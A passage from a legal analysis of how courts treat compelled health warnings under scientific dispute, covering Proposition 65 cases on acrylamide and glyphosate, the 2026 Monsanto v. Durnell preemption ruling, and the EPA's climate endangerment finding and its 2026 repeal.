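An even split in the evidence favored the businesses because the state has to prove that its warning qualifies for the lenient test. If a judge cannot tell from the evidence whether the warning is settled fact, the state loses. The stage of the case also helped the businesses, because an appeals court reviewing a preliminary injunction asks only whether the trial judge abused her discretion. A judge who sees three respectable sources on each side can reasonably conclude that the matter is in dispute,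 so the Ninth Circuit did not have to decide which side had the better science.

Both sides could be right, because the three agencies assessed hazard, while the cancer society and the cancer institute discussed the risk from the amounts people eat. The judges could have said that scientists generally agreed on the hazard but had little evidence about the risk. The result for the warning would have been the same, because customers want to know about the risk from their food.

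### What "known" means

The wording made the state's case harder. Companies that wanted protection from lawsuits had to tell customers that the product could expose them to acrylamide, "which is known to the State of California to cause cancer". In Proposition 65, "known" is a technical term that means the chemical is on the list, possibly because of animal studies alone. The judges thought the warning would mislead consumers, because a shopper would naturally take "known" to mean that scientists know the chemical causes cancer in people. Troutman Pepper (2022), a law firm, summarizes the problem by saying that a reasonable person would think the warning applied to humans, when the data came from mice.

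A legislature can define a word however it likes for its own purposes, but a company that has to print the word is addressing people who haven't read the definition. A warning that uses a statutory term such as "catastrophic risk" could face the same objection.

### Why private lawsuits mattered

In theory, no company had to use the state's wording, or any warning at all if its product was safe enough. In 2025 the state used this to argue that it had not compelled anyone to speak, because the chamber had not shown that any member's food exceeded the permitted level of acrylamide.

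The trial judge rejected the argument because of how Proposition 65 works in practice. Anyone can sue "in the public interest" after giving 60 days' notice, if no public prosecutor has taken up the case. A successful plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty and recovers legal fees. The plaintiff only has to make a credible claim that the product contains some of the chemical. The company then has to prove that the exposure is low enough, usually by hiring experts. An earlier California court had called starting such a case "almost absurdly easy". The chamber counted 686 notices of violation, 92 lawsuits and 90 settlements over acrylamide after it sued in 2019. When the Ninth Circuit briefly lifted the injunction in 2021 at CERT's request, private enforcers sent 120 notices in less than ten months.

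The state also set the permitted level at only 0.2 micrograms a day, which Neal Fortin, a food law professor, estimates is about the amount in a single French fry (Fortin (2026), in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*). Companies could therefore be sued over almost any baked or fried product. Judge Mueller had noted the "heavy litigation burden" on companies that wrote their own warnings (quoted in BCLP's *Ninth Circuit Upholds The Injunction Against New Cal Prop 65 Acrylamide Cases*). The lawsuits made the optional wording nearly compulsory, and the judges treated it that way.

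### Two softer wordings

California rewrote the warning twice. Six months after the 2021 injunction, it issued a version that dropped "known", called acrylamide "a probable human carcinogen", and added that many factors affect a person's risk, including how much they consume. That version took effect in 2023. Later that year, the Ninth Circuit rejected several wordings of the warning for glyphosate, including one that reported disagreement among agencies.

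The state's third attempt at an acrylamide warning took effect in January 2025. A company could tell customers that the product might expose them to acrylamide, and then quote one of three agencies, for example by stating that IARC "has found that acrylamide is probably carcinogenic to humans". Every part of this warning was true. By then the state effectively conceded that its first two wordings were unconstitutional, and it defended only the third.

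On May 2, 2025, the trial court permanently blocked all three warnings. The judge accepted that each sentence of the newest warning was true. But since the Berkeley case, the Ninth Circuit had adopted Friedland's approach of considering the impression the whole warning gives. Anyone who saw "WARNING" on a packet, followed by a cancer agency's view of an ingredient, would conclude that eating the food raised their risk of cancer, which scientists had not settled.

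The state pointed to Berkeley's notice, which had also repeated what an agency had said. The judge answered that Berkeley had told people only that they might exceed a federal guideline, without mentioning any effect of doing so, whereas California's warning named cancer. He also wrote that the state "cannot have it both ways" by defending the words as a neutral report of agency findings while justifying the law by the need to warn people about cancer.

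That argument is hard for any government to escape. A warning hardly serves its purpose unless it makes customers more worried, and if it does, it conveys a message about risk that the government has to be able to support. Berkeley could both worry customers and support its message only because the FCC had set a limit that the city could cite.

After the warning failed the Zauderer test, it also failed the stricter Central Hudson test. The judge reasoned that misleading people about cancer does not protect their health and that, as in the glyphosate case, the state could spread the message itself.

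The state brought stronger evidence this time. Gina Solomon, a physician, testified that rodents and humans process acrylamide in similar ways, and that studies of diet are poorly suited to detecting a cancer that may take decades to develop. Kurt Straif, who once headed the IARC program that classifies carcinogens, cited newer studies linking acrylamide in food to some ovarian, breast and endometrial cancers. But the chamber's epidemiologist reviewed 62 studies and found no reliable evidence of a higher cancer risk. The FDA, one of the five bodies the state treats as authoritative, had written in 2024 that the risk to humans was "not clear".

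A judge usually has to hold a trial when experts contradict each other on an important fact. Here the judge ruled without one because he had to decide only whether scientists disagreed about acrylamide in food causing cancer, not whether it does. The competing testimony helped to prove that they disagreed. The state's better evidence could not help much unless it persuaded the scientists who doubted the link as well as the judge.

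The state gave notice of appeal on June 2, 2025, and a mediation session was scheduled for February 3, 2026, according to the National Law Review. In a 2026 review of the case, Fortin described the injunction as still barring the state and private enforcers from requiring the cancer warning on food. California also lists acrylamide for reproductive harm, but Sidley's *California Federal Court Finds Prop 65 Warnings for Dietary Acrylamide Violate First* notes that the permitted level for that harm is 140 micrograms a day, 700 times the level for cancer.

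In a case brought by the Personal Care Products Council, the same federal district court also issued a preliminary injunction in June 2024 against the Proposition 65 warning for titanium dioxide, a white pigment common in cosmetics, on free-speech grounds. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm involved in the case, groups it with the glyphosate and acrylamide cases in a growing line of decisions against warnings where the science is unsettled.

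### How much dissent is enough

In the Ninth Circuit, then, a compelled health warning is controversial unless a strong scientific consensus supports the message an ordinary customer would take from it. A warning can fail this test even if every sentence in it is literally true and it attributes the claim to a respected agency. Consensus that something is a hazard is not enough if customers will understand the warning as a statement about risk.

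The judges have not defined what counts as a strong consensus. The 2025 ruling says "there need not be complete consensus", so a few dissenters should not be enough to defeat a warning, but an even split among major scientific bodies is. The cases do not settle what happens in between, such as when four agencies in five agree, or when most individual scientists believe in a danger that official bodies have not yet assessed. The second situation is common with new technologies, because official assessments take years.

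They also don't settle whose dissent counts. The state pointed out that Andrew Maier, the chamber's toxicologist, had once directed an organization partly funded by industry groups, and that food companies had helped pay for his published work on acrylamide. The judge noted this in a footnote but did not have to decide whether to discount Maier, since the FDA, the National Cancer Institute and the American Cancer Society had expressed doubts of their own. If the only doubters were scientists paid by manufacturers, a court would have to decide whether their doubt counts, which is the question the tobacco companies' conduct raises. Companies already have an incentive to fund such doubt. The law firm King & Spalding advises those that receive a Proposition 65 notice to review the state of the science on the chemical, because a lack of consensus is now a defense (King & Spalding's *New Federal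 Court Decision Holds Proposition 65 Warnings Are Not Required* (2025)).

As under the Fifth Circuit's definition, the size of the possible harm does not affect whether a warning is controversial. Courts might consider it later, as part of the government's interest under the Central Hudson test. But the acrylamide warning failed that test because the judge had already concluded that it was misleading, even though he fully accepted the state's interest in public health.

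## Glyphosate: five wordings rejected, then a federal finding that settled the matter

The major scientific bodies were evenly split on acrylamide, but on glyphosate one agency supported California's position and nearly every regulator opposed it. Between 2018 and 2023, federal judges rejected five wordings of the state's cancer warning for the weedkiller on free-speech grounds, including one that reported both sides of the dispute. Those rulings did not stop people with cancer from suing Monsanto in state courts for failing to warn them about Roundup, its glyphosate weedkiller, and some won large verdicts. The Supreme Court stopped those suits in June 2026 because the EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning.

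### One agency against the rest

Monsanto began selling Roundup, a glyphosate weedkiller, in 1974. Farmers had limited use for it at first because it killed their crops along with the weeds. In the mid-1990s the company developed seeds for crops that could survive it, and sales soared. Americans now use glyphosate on an area about three times the size of California, according to *NRDC v. USEPA* (2022), a Ninth Circuit ruling on the EPA's review of the chemical.

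In March 2015 IARC brought together 17 scientists for eight days to review several herbicides. They classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", the second-highest of IARC's four groups, based on "sufficient evidence" that it caused cancer in laboratory animals and "limited evidence" that it did so in people. Some studies of people had linked exposure to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells.

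California's Proposition 65 list must include any substance that IARC lists as a human or animal carcinogen. The agency that keeps the list, the Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), therefore had to add glyphosate, and did so in July 2017. California thus declared the chemical "known to the state" to cause cancer, although OEHHA had reviewed it twice in drinking water, most recently in 2007, and had concluded both times that it was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. Monsanto challenged the listing in state court and lost.

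The EPA had considered glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer since 1991. After IARC's classification, it reviewed the evidence again and reached the same conclusion. In 2018 it criticized IARC for considering only some of the available studies, for including tests on worms, fish and reptiles, and for working without outside peer review or public comment. Regulators in Europe, Canada, Japan and elsewhere agreed with the EPA.

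The EPA's *Glyphosate*, a web page updated in August 2026, attributes the disagreement partly to IARC assessing hazard while the EPA assesses risk. This explanation is incomplete because "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" is one of five descriptions of a chemical's hazard in the EPA's own guidelines, and the agency chooses among them before it estimates exposure. The agencies disagreed about the hazard of glyphosate itself, whereas those that assessed acrylamide mostly agreed that it was a hazard.

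### Five attempts at a warning

Monsanto and a group of farm and business associations sued in November 2017, before the duty to warn took effect. Once it did, they would have to print a warning they believed was false or risk being sued. The case, *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta*, went first to Judge William Shubb in the federal trial court for eastern California.

The standard Proposition 65 warning would have told customers that the product could expose them to glyphosate, a chemical "known to the State of California to cause cancer". Judge Shubb suspended the requirement in February 2018. He thought, as the judges in the acrylamide case later did, that ordinary customers would misunderstand "known" and conclude that glyphosate causes cancer, when only IARC had said that it probably does. He also thought that the state's regulations would probably forbid a more hedged warning,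 so California apparently could not comply with both its own rules and the First Amendment.

The state's lawyers proposed two alternatives a month later. One dropped "known" and described glyphosate as "listed as causing cancer pursuant to the requirements of California law", with a link to a state website. Judge Shubb thought this conveyed essentially the same message. He also held that a website could not fix a defective warning, because the label itself has to satisfy the First Amendment.

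The other alternative explained the listing by telling customers that IARC had determined that glyphosate presents a cancer hazard. It added that the EPA had "tentatively concluded in a draft document" that it does not. Judge Shubb had suggested something similar at an earlier hearing, but the state's lawyers had refused because it would "dilute" the warning. He now rejected this wording because he thought customers would believe that the evidence was evenly balanced, or even that it favored IARC, since the label called only the EPA's conclusion tentative. The word "tentatively" was accurate, because the EPA's risk assessment was still a draft.

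In 2019 the state proposed a longer warning that reported the EPA's conclusion, this time without calling it tentative, and summarized IARC's evidence, including how limited the human evidence was. But it still began with the statement that California "has determined that glyphosate is known to cause cancer under Proposition 65". Judge Shubb rejected this version too, and in June 2020 he permanently barred the state from requiring a warning for glyphosate.

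On appeal, the state relied mainly on that 2019 text and on the court's decision about Berkeley's phone notice. It argued that the court should check each sentence, as it had for Berkeley. In November 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the state, two to one. Judge Consuelo Callahan, writing for the majority, was willing to assume that every sentence was literally true, but held that this was not enough because true sentences can be misleading together.

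A warning can mislead even when every word is accurate. If a city made a man post a notice on his front door that one witness considers him a thief and that the police disagree, his neighbors would still suspect him. Judge Callahan thought the 2019 text would similarly leave customers believing that California knows glyphosate causes cancer, whatever they read afterwards about the EPA.

She distinguished the phone notice from California's warning on two grounds. Berkeley had never claimed to know that phones make people ill, and its notice repeated a federal rule whose existence nobody disputed. California wanted companies to repeat a scientific finding that the responsible federal agency considered wrong.

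### Why the word "risk" counted against the last one

While the appeal was pending, California wrote a fifth version. OEHHA adopted it as a regulation in September 2022, which removed Judge Shubb's worry that a hedged warning would break the state's own rules. The label would have told customers that using the product could expose them to glyphosate, that IARC had classified the chemical as probably carcinogenic, and that the EPA had determined it was not likely to be. It added that "other authorities have made similar determinations" and that many factors "affect your potential risk", such as the level and length of exposure. It also gave a web address for advice on reducing exposure.

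OEHHA had consulted the EPA, the main opponent of California's cancer claim, about the text. The EPA had rejected the standard warning in 2019, but according to the California Attorney General's *Supplemental Brief* (2022), it wrote in April 2022 that it would not consider the new version false or misleading and could approve it for product labels. The federal government repeated this in a brief to the Supreme Court in another Roundup case.

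The majority still rejected it. Judge Callahan thought customers would conclude that scientists were about evenly divided, because the text put IARC and the EPA on an equal footing and "other authorities" was too vague to show how many regulators disagreed with IARC.

The word "risk" was a further problem because IARC had found only a hazard, and no regulator had found a risk. Judge Callahan wrote that a reasonable customer would understand the sentence about "your potential risk" to mean that a risk existed. The sentence does assume some risk, although OEHHA presumably added it to reassure people with little exposure, and many readers would take it that way.

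Replacing "risk" with "hazard" would probably not have saved the warning. The majority held that the warning would be controversial even if it were purely factual, because scientists had not resolved the debate and companies would have to replace their own message with the state's claim that glyphosate is dangerous to health. The majority saw no point in sending the new text back to Judge Shubb, because better wording could not end the scientific dispute.

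A label that described the evidence as the judges saw it would have to tell customers that almost every regulator who has looked at glyphosate thinks it unlikely to cause cancer. That would hardly be a warning. On this reasoning, a state with a minority scientific view cannot make its warning acceptable to the courts by describing the disagreement more carefully.

The majority added that a company's objection to a message does not by itself make the message controversial. The objection counted here because most of the authorities agreed with the companies.

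### What the state could still do

The warning also failed the stricter Central Hudson test. The judges accepted that California has a substantial interest in its residents' health, but held that the warning did not directly advance that interest, because no regulator had confirmed the risk and only a small part of the scientific community recognized the hazard. They added that the state could post its view of glyphosate on its own website or run an advertising campaign.

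The state can therefore still tell the public that it thinks glyphosate causes cancer, even without a consensus. But a website is a weak substitute for a label, because a gardener choosing a weedkiller sees the bottle and may never think to look up the state's opinion. It is also a little strange to tell the voters who passed Proposition 65 to rely on the state's own publicity, since the measure's preamble declared that state agencies were failing to protect them from hazardous chemicals.

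Judge Callahan acknowledged that waiting for the science to settle can be dangerous, but she wrote that evolving science is "all the more reason to provide robust First Amendment protections". That reverses the usual precautionary argument, which treats uncertainty about a serious harm as a reason to warn people early.

The glyphosate panel did not decide whether a government can ever compel an accurate but controversial statement if its reasons are strong enough. The judges in the acrylamide case had also left this undecided, noting that no court seemed to have ruled it out. A controversial warning could therefore still survive the Central Hudson test, at least in theory. A state might argue that preventing thousands of deaths is a stronger justification than preventing an uncertain number of cancers. It would still have to explain how a warning about an unconfirmed risk directly advances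 its interest, which California could not do.

### Judge Schroeder's dissent, and disputes that companies create

Judge Mary Schroeder would at least have sent the 2022 text back to the trial court, which had never considered it. She described the text as five factually accurate sentences. In her view, the majority had rejected it because of the disagreement it disclosed.

Judge Schroeder thought the Supreme Court's decision about crisis pregnancy centers was a poor guide, because abortion is exceptionally divisive and the case had nothing to do with protecting consumers. The majority had also objected that the warning's message was at odds with the companies' businesses. She answered that this is true of every warning, since it gives people a reason not to buy a product the manufacturer wants to sell. She also accused the majority of abandoning the sentence-by-sentence method of the Berkeley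 decision for the approach of that decision's dissenting judge.

She worried more broadly that companies would learn to create disputes. She cited *Merchants of Doubt*, the history of the scientists who helped the tobacco industry, and argued that a statement can be uncontroversial even if scientists are not unanimous. Groups that filed briefs supporting California similarly argued that if a dispute is enough to defeat a warning, large companies have an incentive to pay for disputes.

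The majority replied in a footnote that the concern "may have some validity" but that nobody had shown this dispute was artificial. That was reasonable on the evidence, since regulators on several continents had reached the same conclusion as the EPA. But the judges did not explain what they would do if a company had manufactured part of a dispute.

In 2025 a scientific journal retracted a review from 2000 that had concluded that Roundup was safe for humans. McKinnon (2026) reports in *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review* that the retraction followed the discovery of ghostwriting. The EPA maintains that the retraction does not affect its assessment, because it reviews individual studies itself and has considered more than 6,000. One discredited review cannot explain the conclusions of regulators around the world. But the journal took 25 years to retract it, and a preliminary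 injunction takes months, so a judge who had to decide in 2018 whether the dispute was genuine could not have used this evidence.

### Why the EPA's own defeat did not help California

The majority relied on the EPA's opinion even though a different panel of the same court had thrown out part of the agency's work a year earlier. In June 2022 that panel reviewed the EPA's 2020 decision that glyphosate posed no risk to human health. Judge Michelle Friedland, who had dissented in the Berkeley phone case, wrote the panel's opinion.

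The EPA's cancer guidelines allow it to call a chemical "not likely" to be carcinogenic only if the data are "robust" enough to show no basis for concern. The agency gave glyphosate that label in the same paper in which it wrote that it could not reach a conclusion about whether glyphosate is linked to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Most of the human studies it examined had found a somewhat higher rate of the disease among exposed people, and pooled analyses put the increase at 30 to 50 percent. The EPA thought chance, bias, or other exposures such as diesel fumes might explain these results. Judge Friedland held that an agency that cannot tell whether a chemical causes a cancer cannot also declare that it is unlikely to cause cancer.

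The panel also objected to how the EPA had handled the animal experiments. Scientists use two main statistical tests to judge whether extra tumors are due to chance. A pairwise test compares animals given a particular dose with animals given none, and a trend test checks whether tumors become more common as the dose rises. Under the guidelines, a significant result on either test is enough to reject chance. The EPA had discounted tumor increases that were apparently significant on the trend test because they were not significant on the pairwise test. It had also used records of how often such tumors occur naturally only when those records weakened the evidence against glyphosate.

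Scientists at the EPA and others advising it had already raised these problems. In December 2015, the agency's own research office criticized how the EPA had treated the human studies and disagreed with the "not likely" conclusion. A panel of outside scientists the agency consulted in 2016 was divided on that conclusion. After the 2022 ruling, the EPA withdrew the whole decision but said its scientific findings had not changed.

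California argued that IARC no longer looked like an outlier. The majority in the warning case answered in a footnote that the ruling had "little bearing on the First Amendment analysis" and noted that the EPA stood by its conclusion and planned to explain it better. Judge Schroeder objected that her colleagues were accepting a promise to do better.

Her criticism is fair as far as it concerns the EPA, whose opinion deserved less weight after another panel had found its reasoning inconsistent. But the outcome would probably have been the same if the majority had ignored the agency, because Judge Friedland had not found that glyphosate causes cancer and the foreign regulators still disagreed with IARC. California needed a strong consensus behind its warning, and flaws in the EPA's reasoning did not create one. The two rulings are consistent because each stopped a regulator from relying on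 uncertain evidence, the EPA to declare glyphosate safe and California to make companies suggest that it was dangerous.

### The suits that free speech could not stop

Judge Shubb's injunction protected companies from Proposition 65's warning requirement but not from ordinary lawsuits. In most states, people injured by a product can sue the manufacturer for failing to warn them of the danger. Tens of thousands of people with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma sued Monsanto after IARC's classification, and the company lost the first three trials. For several years, juries could order Monsanto to pay damages for omitting a cancer warning that California could not require.

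A jury can decide what caused one person's illness without a scientific consensus. When the Ninth Circuit upheld one of the verdicts in 2021, it wrote that the other expert testimony would probably have led the jurors to blame glyphosate even if they had never heard of IARC's classification.

Monsanto's best defense was federal pesticide law. John Durnell, a Missouri man who had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, sued in 2019. The jury awarded him $1.25 million for the company's failure to warn, and a state appeals court upheld the award. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*.

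Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA). Under FIFRA, a company cannot sell a pesticide until the EPA has registered it, and the EPA must first determine that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health and nothing false or misleading. The company must then use the approved label, and it needs the EPA's permission to change a statement about the product's hazards. If it changes the label on its own, it can face civil and criminal penalties.

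FIFRA also has a preemption clause, which forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Supreme Court had held in 2005 that the state rules behind a failure-to-warn suit count as requirements, because they set a standard for what a label must say. The EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Durnell's suit would have required one. The justices concluded that his claim imposed a different requirement and that FIFRA barred it.

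Justice Kavanaugh found support in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 decision about medical devices. In that case, which concerned a nearly identical clause, the Court held that the FDA's approval of a device created federal requirements that displaced state ones. He saw no good reason to treat the EPA's approval of a pesticide label differently. He also thought it unfair to punish a company for using the label the government required.

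None of this depended on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Justice Kavanaugh listed the EPA's reviews since 1991 and mentioned the foreign regulators who agreed, but he did not weigh the studies. He cited the 2022 ruling against the EPA's decision without discussing that decision's flaws. The approval mattered because it legally bound the manufacturer, and it would have mattered just as much if most independent scientists had sided with IARC. In the free-speech case, the EPA's opinion was one piece of evidence about the state of the science, but under FIFRA, its decision about the label was conclusive against the states until the agency changed it.

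### What the dissenters answered

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had misidentified the federal requirement. FIFRA forbids selling a "misbranded" pesticide, including one whose label lacks a necessary warning. Missouri law also requires adequate warnings. In her view the two duties were equivalent, and the 2005 decision had allowed states to enforce duties that match the federal ones.

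Her best textual evidence was a provision under which registration is not a defense to any offense under the act. Registration is only "prima facie evidence" that a label complies, meaning that it counts as proof until someone produces better evidence. She argued that if the EPA's approval does not settle whether a label meets the federal standard, that approval cannot be a rule that overrides state law. Her example came from Monsanto's own history. The EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999, then decided that the label should have warned users that the product could leak onto them, and fined the company for selling a misbranded pesticide.

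The majority answered that the provision covers only enforcement by the EPA, and that the government had told the Court it does not bring such cases against companies for using an approved label. Jackson's example shows that it had brought at least one. But an occasional federal fine does not necessarily mean that Congress wanted juries in fifty states to second-guess the EPA on each label, especially when it had put the clause under the heading "Uniformity".

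The justices also disagreed about what happens when new evidence appears. Kavanaugh wrote that manufacturers must report it, that anyone may petition the EPA to change a registration, and that courts can review the agency's answer. Jackson thought lawsuits give companies a reason to look for dangers and keep their labels current. She noted that the EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings to other pesticides without prior approval at least six times, including to one owned by Bayer, Monsanto's parent company.

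Thousands of claims were still pending, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability from popular weed killer* (2026). Monsanto expects the ruling to end those based on a failure to warn, which it says are the great majority. High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label* quotes the company as saying it is still pursuing the nationwide settlement it proposed in February 2026.

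### Why the second route needed a statute

Monsanto won because Congress had required the EPA to approve each label, let it make manufacturers use that label, and forbidden states to require anything different. A federal agency cannot displace state law merely by announcing that a product is safe. Without the ban on different state requirements, Monsanto would have had to rely on its other argument, that it could not obey both federal and state rules. The majority did not need to consider that argument.

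Federal law can override a state or local warning even without a preemption clause. A judge blocked Berkeley's phone notice, reasoning that it upset a balance the FCC was entitled to strike. But Congress had given the FCC authority over phones, and the agency had already set a limit. A state warning is much less likely to be preempted where no federal agency has that kind of power. The Durnell ruling will probably apply to other federally regulated products, because Congress has put similar preemption clauses in several other laws, including those on meat, eggs and cosmetics. A federal effort to displace state AI laws would need a comparable basis in a statute.

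Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but questioned whether an agency's decision can override state law. He pointed out that the Constitution makes federal "Laws" supreme over state law, and that an agency's decision is not obviously a law, since Congress did not pass it and the president did not sign it. No other justice joined his opinion. If more justices shared his doubts, agencies would find it harder to override state warnings by reaching the opposite conclusion.

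### The federal scientists disagree

Five months after the Supreme Court ruled, scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, published new reviews of the evidence. Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026) reported that one review found an association between glyphosate-based weedkillers and blood cancers in people, and another found that glyphosate caused several types of tumor in laboratory animals. The NIH is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, whose secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long argued that glyphosate is dangerous.

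The reviews did not settle the science. Gideon M-K objects in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) that they contain no new data and that the existing data do not support much of a link with cancer. The EPA promised to evaluate the reviews like any other study. It was already updating its own assessment, and in August it expected to finish by late 2026. By late September the expected date was early 2027, according to *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026).

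If the NIH reviews hold up, a judge could no longer write that IARC "stands essentially alone". But California might still lose a free-speech case, because the scientific dispute would be more even but not resolved, and an even split was enough to defeat the acrylamide warning. California would also face the Durnell ruling if it tried to put the warning on the label, where only the EPA can now require a cancer warning. If the EPA did require one, states could enforce the same requirement.

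A state convinced by the NIH reviews could still restrict glyphosate. FIFRA's preemption clause covers labeling and packaging, but a separate provision lets states regulate the sale and use of pesticides. Justice Kavanaugh noted that a state could ban a pesticide within its borders. FIFRA would not stop California from banning the sale of Roundup, even though the state cannot make Monsanto print that glyphosate probably causes cancer.

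## Climate change: an agency finding of danger, made and withdrawn

California could not require its cancer warning on Roundup, largely because the EPA disagreed with it. On climate change, the EPA had to declare the danger before it could order carmakers to limit greenhouse gas emissions. It refused in 2003, declared the danger in 2009 and withdrew the declaration in February 2026. The First Amendment played no part, because no company had to repeat the EPA's conclusion. Opponents challenged the declaration over the evidence, then over the meaning of the statute, and succeeded after an election put them in charge of the agency.

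### What the Clean Air Act requires

Under section 202(a)(1) of the act, the head of the EPA must set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that "in his judgment" causes or contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The agency therefore has to decide whether the pollution endangers people and whether new vehicles add to it. If it finds both, it must regulate.

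Congress worded the law so that the EPA has to show only that it can reasonably expect harm from the pollution, not that the pollution has already hurt anyone. Congress also defined "welfare" to include effects on climate.

The finding alone costs carmakers nothing, but every limit on vehicle emissions depends on it, so opponents who defeat the finding don't have to fight the limits one at a time.

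### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

In 1998 a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a communications plan that defined victory partly as average citizens recognizing "uncertainties in climate science". In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz advised Republicans to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the center of the debate, warning that voters would change their views if they came to think the science was settled.

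The EPA made a more respectable version of the argument in 2003, when it rejected a petition from environmental groups to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act did not cover climate change, and that it would not regulate yet even if it could. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a Harvard Law School analysis, quotes the agency's reference to "complex and still evolving science".

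The agency relied heavily on a 2001 National Research Council report, in which scientists wrote that a causal link between rising greenhouse gases and warming could not be "unequivocally established". The same scientists opened the report by stating that greenhouse gases from human activities were causing temperatures to rise. Careful scientists nearly always state what they don't know, and an agency that would rather wait can quote that statement alone.

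Massachusetts and others sued. In *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2005), a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit let the refusal stand. One judge thought that the challengers had no right to sue. Another, Judge Raymond Randolph, accepted that the EPA could consider scientific uncertainty and decide to wait. The third dissented.

### What the Supreme Court required

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that it had "little trouble" concluding that greenhouse gases fit the act's definition of an air pollutant. The Court also held that the EPA could not refuse to act merely because some uncertainty remained. If the uncertainty was too profound for a "reasoned judgment" about whether greenhouse gases contribute to global warming, the agency had to say so. Otherwise it had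 to answer the scientific question, even if it preferred other policies.

Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that the EPA had already explained, at length, that the science was too uncertain. Much depends, then, on who decides when doubt is profound enough. The majority left that decision to the agency but required it to give reasons that a court could review.

This test leaves room for much more scientific doubt than the Zauderer test, under which a warning label fails if its message is unsettled. An agency can find a danger while scientists still disagree, as long as it can explain why the evidence supports its judgment. Studies could therefore justify a limit on emissions even if they were too contested to justify a compelled warning.

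The EPA had also argued that limits on American cars would do little about a global problem. When the majority ruled that Massachusetts had the right to sue, it answered that agencies usually "whittle away" at large problems over time, and that American transport alone emitted enough carbon dioxide to rank third in the world, behind the European Union and China. The EPA made the same argument again in 2026.

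### The finding and its first challengers

In December 2009 the EPA found that six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, endanger public health and welfare, and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. It relied mainly on assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, and by American scientific bodies. The agency issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010 and later made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities.

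Ten petitions asked the EPA to reconsider its finding. Some cited emails stolen from climate researchers at a British university as evidence that data had been manipulated. The EPA denied all ten in 2010, addressing their scientific claims one by one in a response of more than 200 pages.

Industry groups and several states then challenged the finding in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that the science was too uncertain and that the EPA had handed its judgment to outside panels. In *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012), the judges unanimously upheld the finding. They wrote that the agency did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it faced a scientific question, and that waiting for certainty would defeat the purpose of a law meant to prevent harm. They reviewed whether the EPA had substantial evidence, without deciding for themselves whether the planet was warming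 dangerously. The agency easily met that standard because it had relied on the major scientific assessments.

The Supreme Court refused to review this part of the ruling. In 2014 it rejected the EPA's attempt to use the same reasoning to require permits from many smaller sources, but left the finding in place. During President Trump's first term, the EPA weakened the vehicle standards but kept the finding.

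### Five scientists and the Energy Department

On the first day of his second term, Trump ordered a review of the finding. On August 1, 2025, the EPA proposed to rescind it, arguing that the law did not authorize it and that the science was too uncertain to support it.

The agency drew on a report that the Energy Department had published in July for its scientific argument. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked five well-known skeptics, called the Climate Working Group, to write it. They argued that mainstream scientists overstated the dangers of climate change. According to Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, led 85 scientists who reviewed the report and called it "not scientifically credible", and 114 public health researchers filed a rebuttal with the EPA.

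Some of the sharpest criticism came from scientists whose work the five had cited. Kristie Ebi, an epidemiologist, said they had correctly reported her finding that some crops grow faster in air with more carbon dioxide but had left out her results on nutrition. When the carbon dioxide concentration doubled, the protein in wheat and rice fell by about 10 percent and the B vitamins by about 30 percent.

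The Ecology Center's *There is No Planet B* reports that in September 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, reaffirmed that burning fossil fuels is causing dangerous warming. The Energy Department did not defend its own report in detail, but told reporters that the draft had served its purpose, which was to "catalyze broader discussion about the certainties and uncertainties of current climate science", according to E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*. The petroleum institute's drafters had wanted much the same from the public in 1998. But the five scientists who wrote the department's report had argued their views openly for years, and nobody has shown that they were insincere.

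The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over how the department had formed the group. They sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires panels that advise the government to meet in public, open their records and have a fair balance of views. A federal judge in Massachusetts held in September 2025 that the act applied to the group. On January 30, 2026, the court declared that the group had violated all three requirements, according to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The court did not rule on whether the report was right. A judge without scientific training can easily tell whether a committee met in secret, so rules like these can be a better defense against a one-sided panel than a debate about its evidence.

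### How much of the repeal rests on science

Two weeks later, on February 12, 2026, the EPA rescinded the finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Trump called climate change "a giant scam" when he announced the decision, but the administration had already deleted the repeal's passages claiming that scientists exaggerate the danger (Chemnick 2026, *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*).

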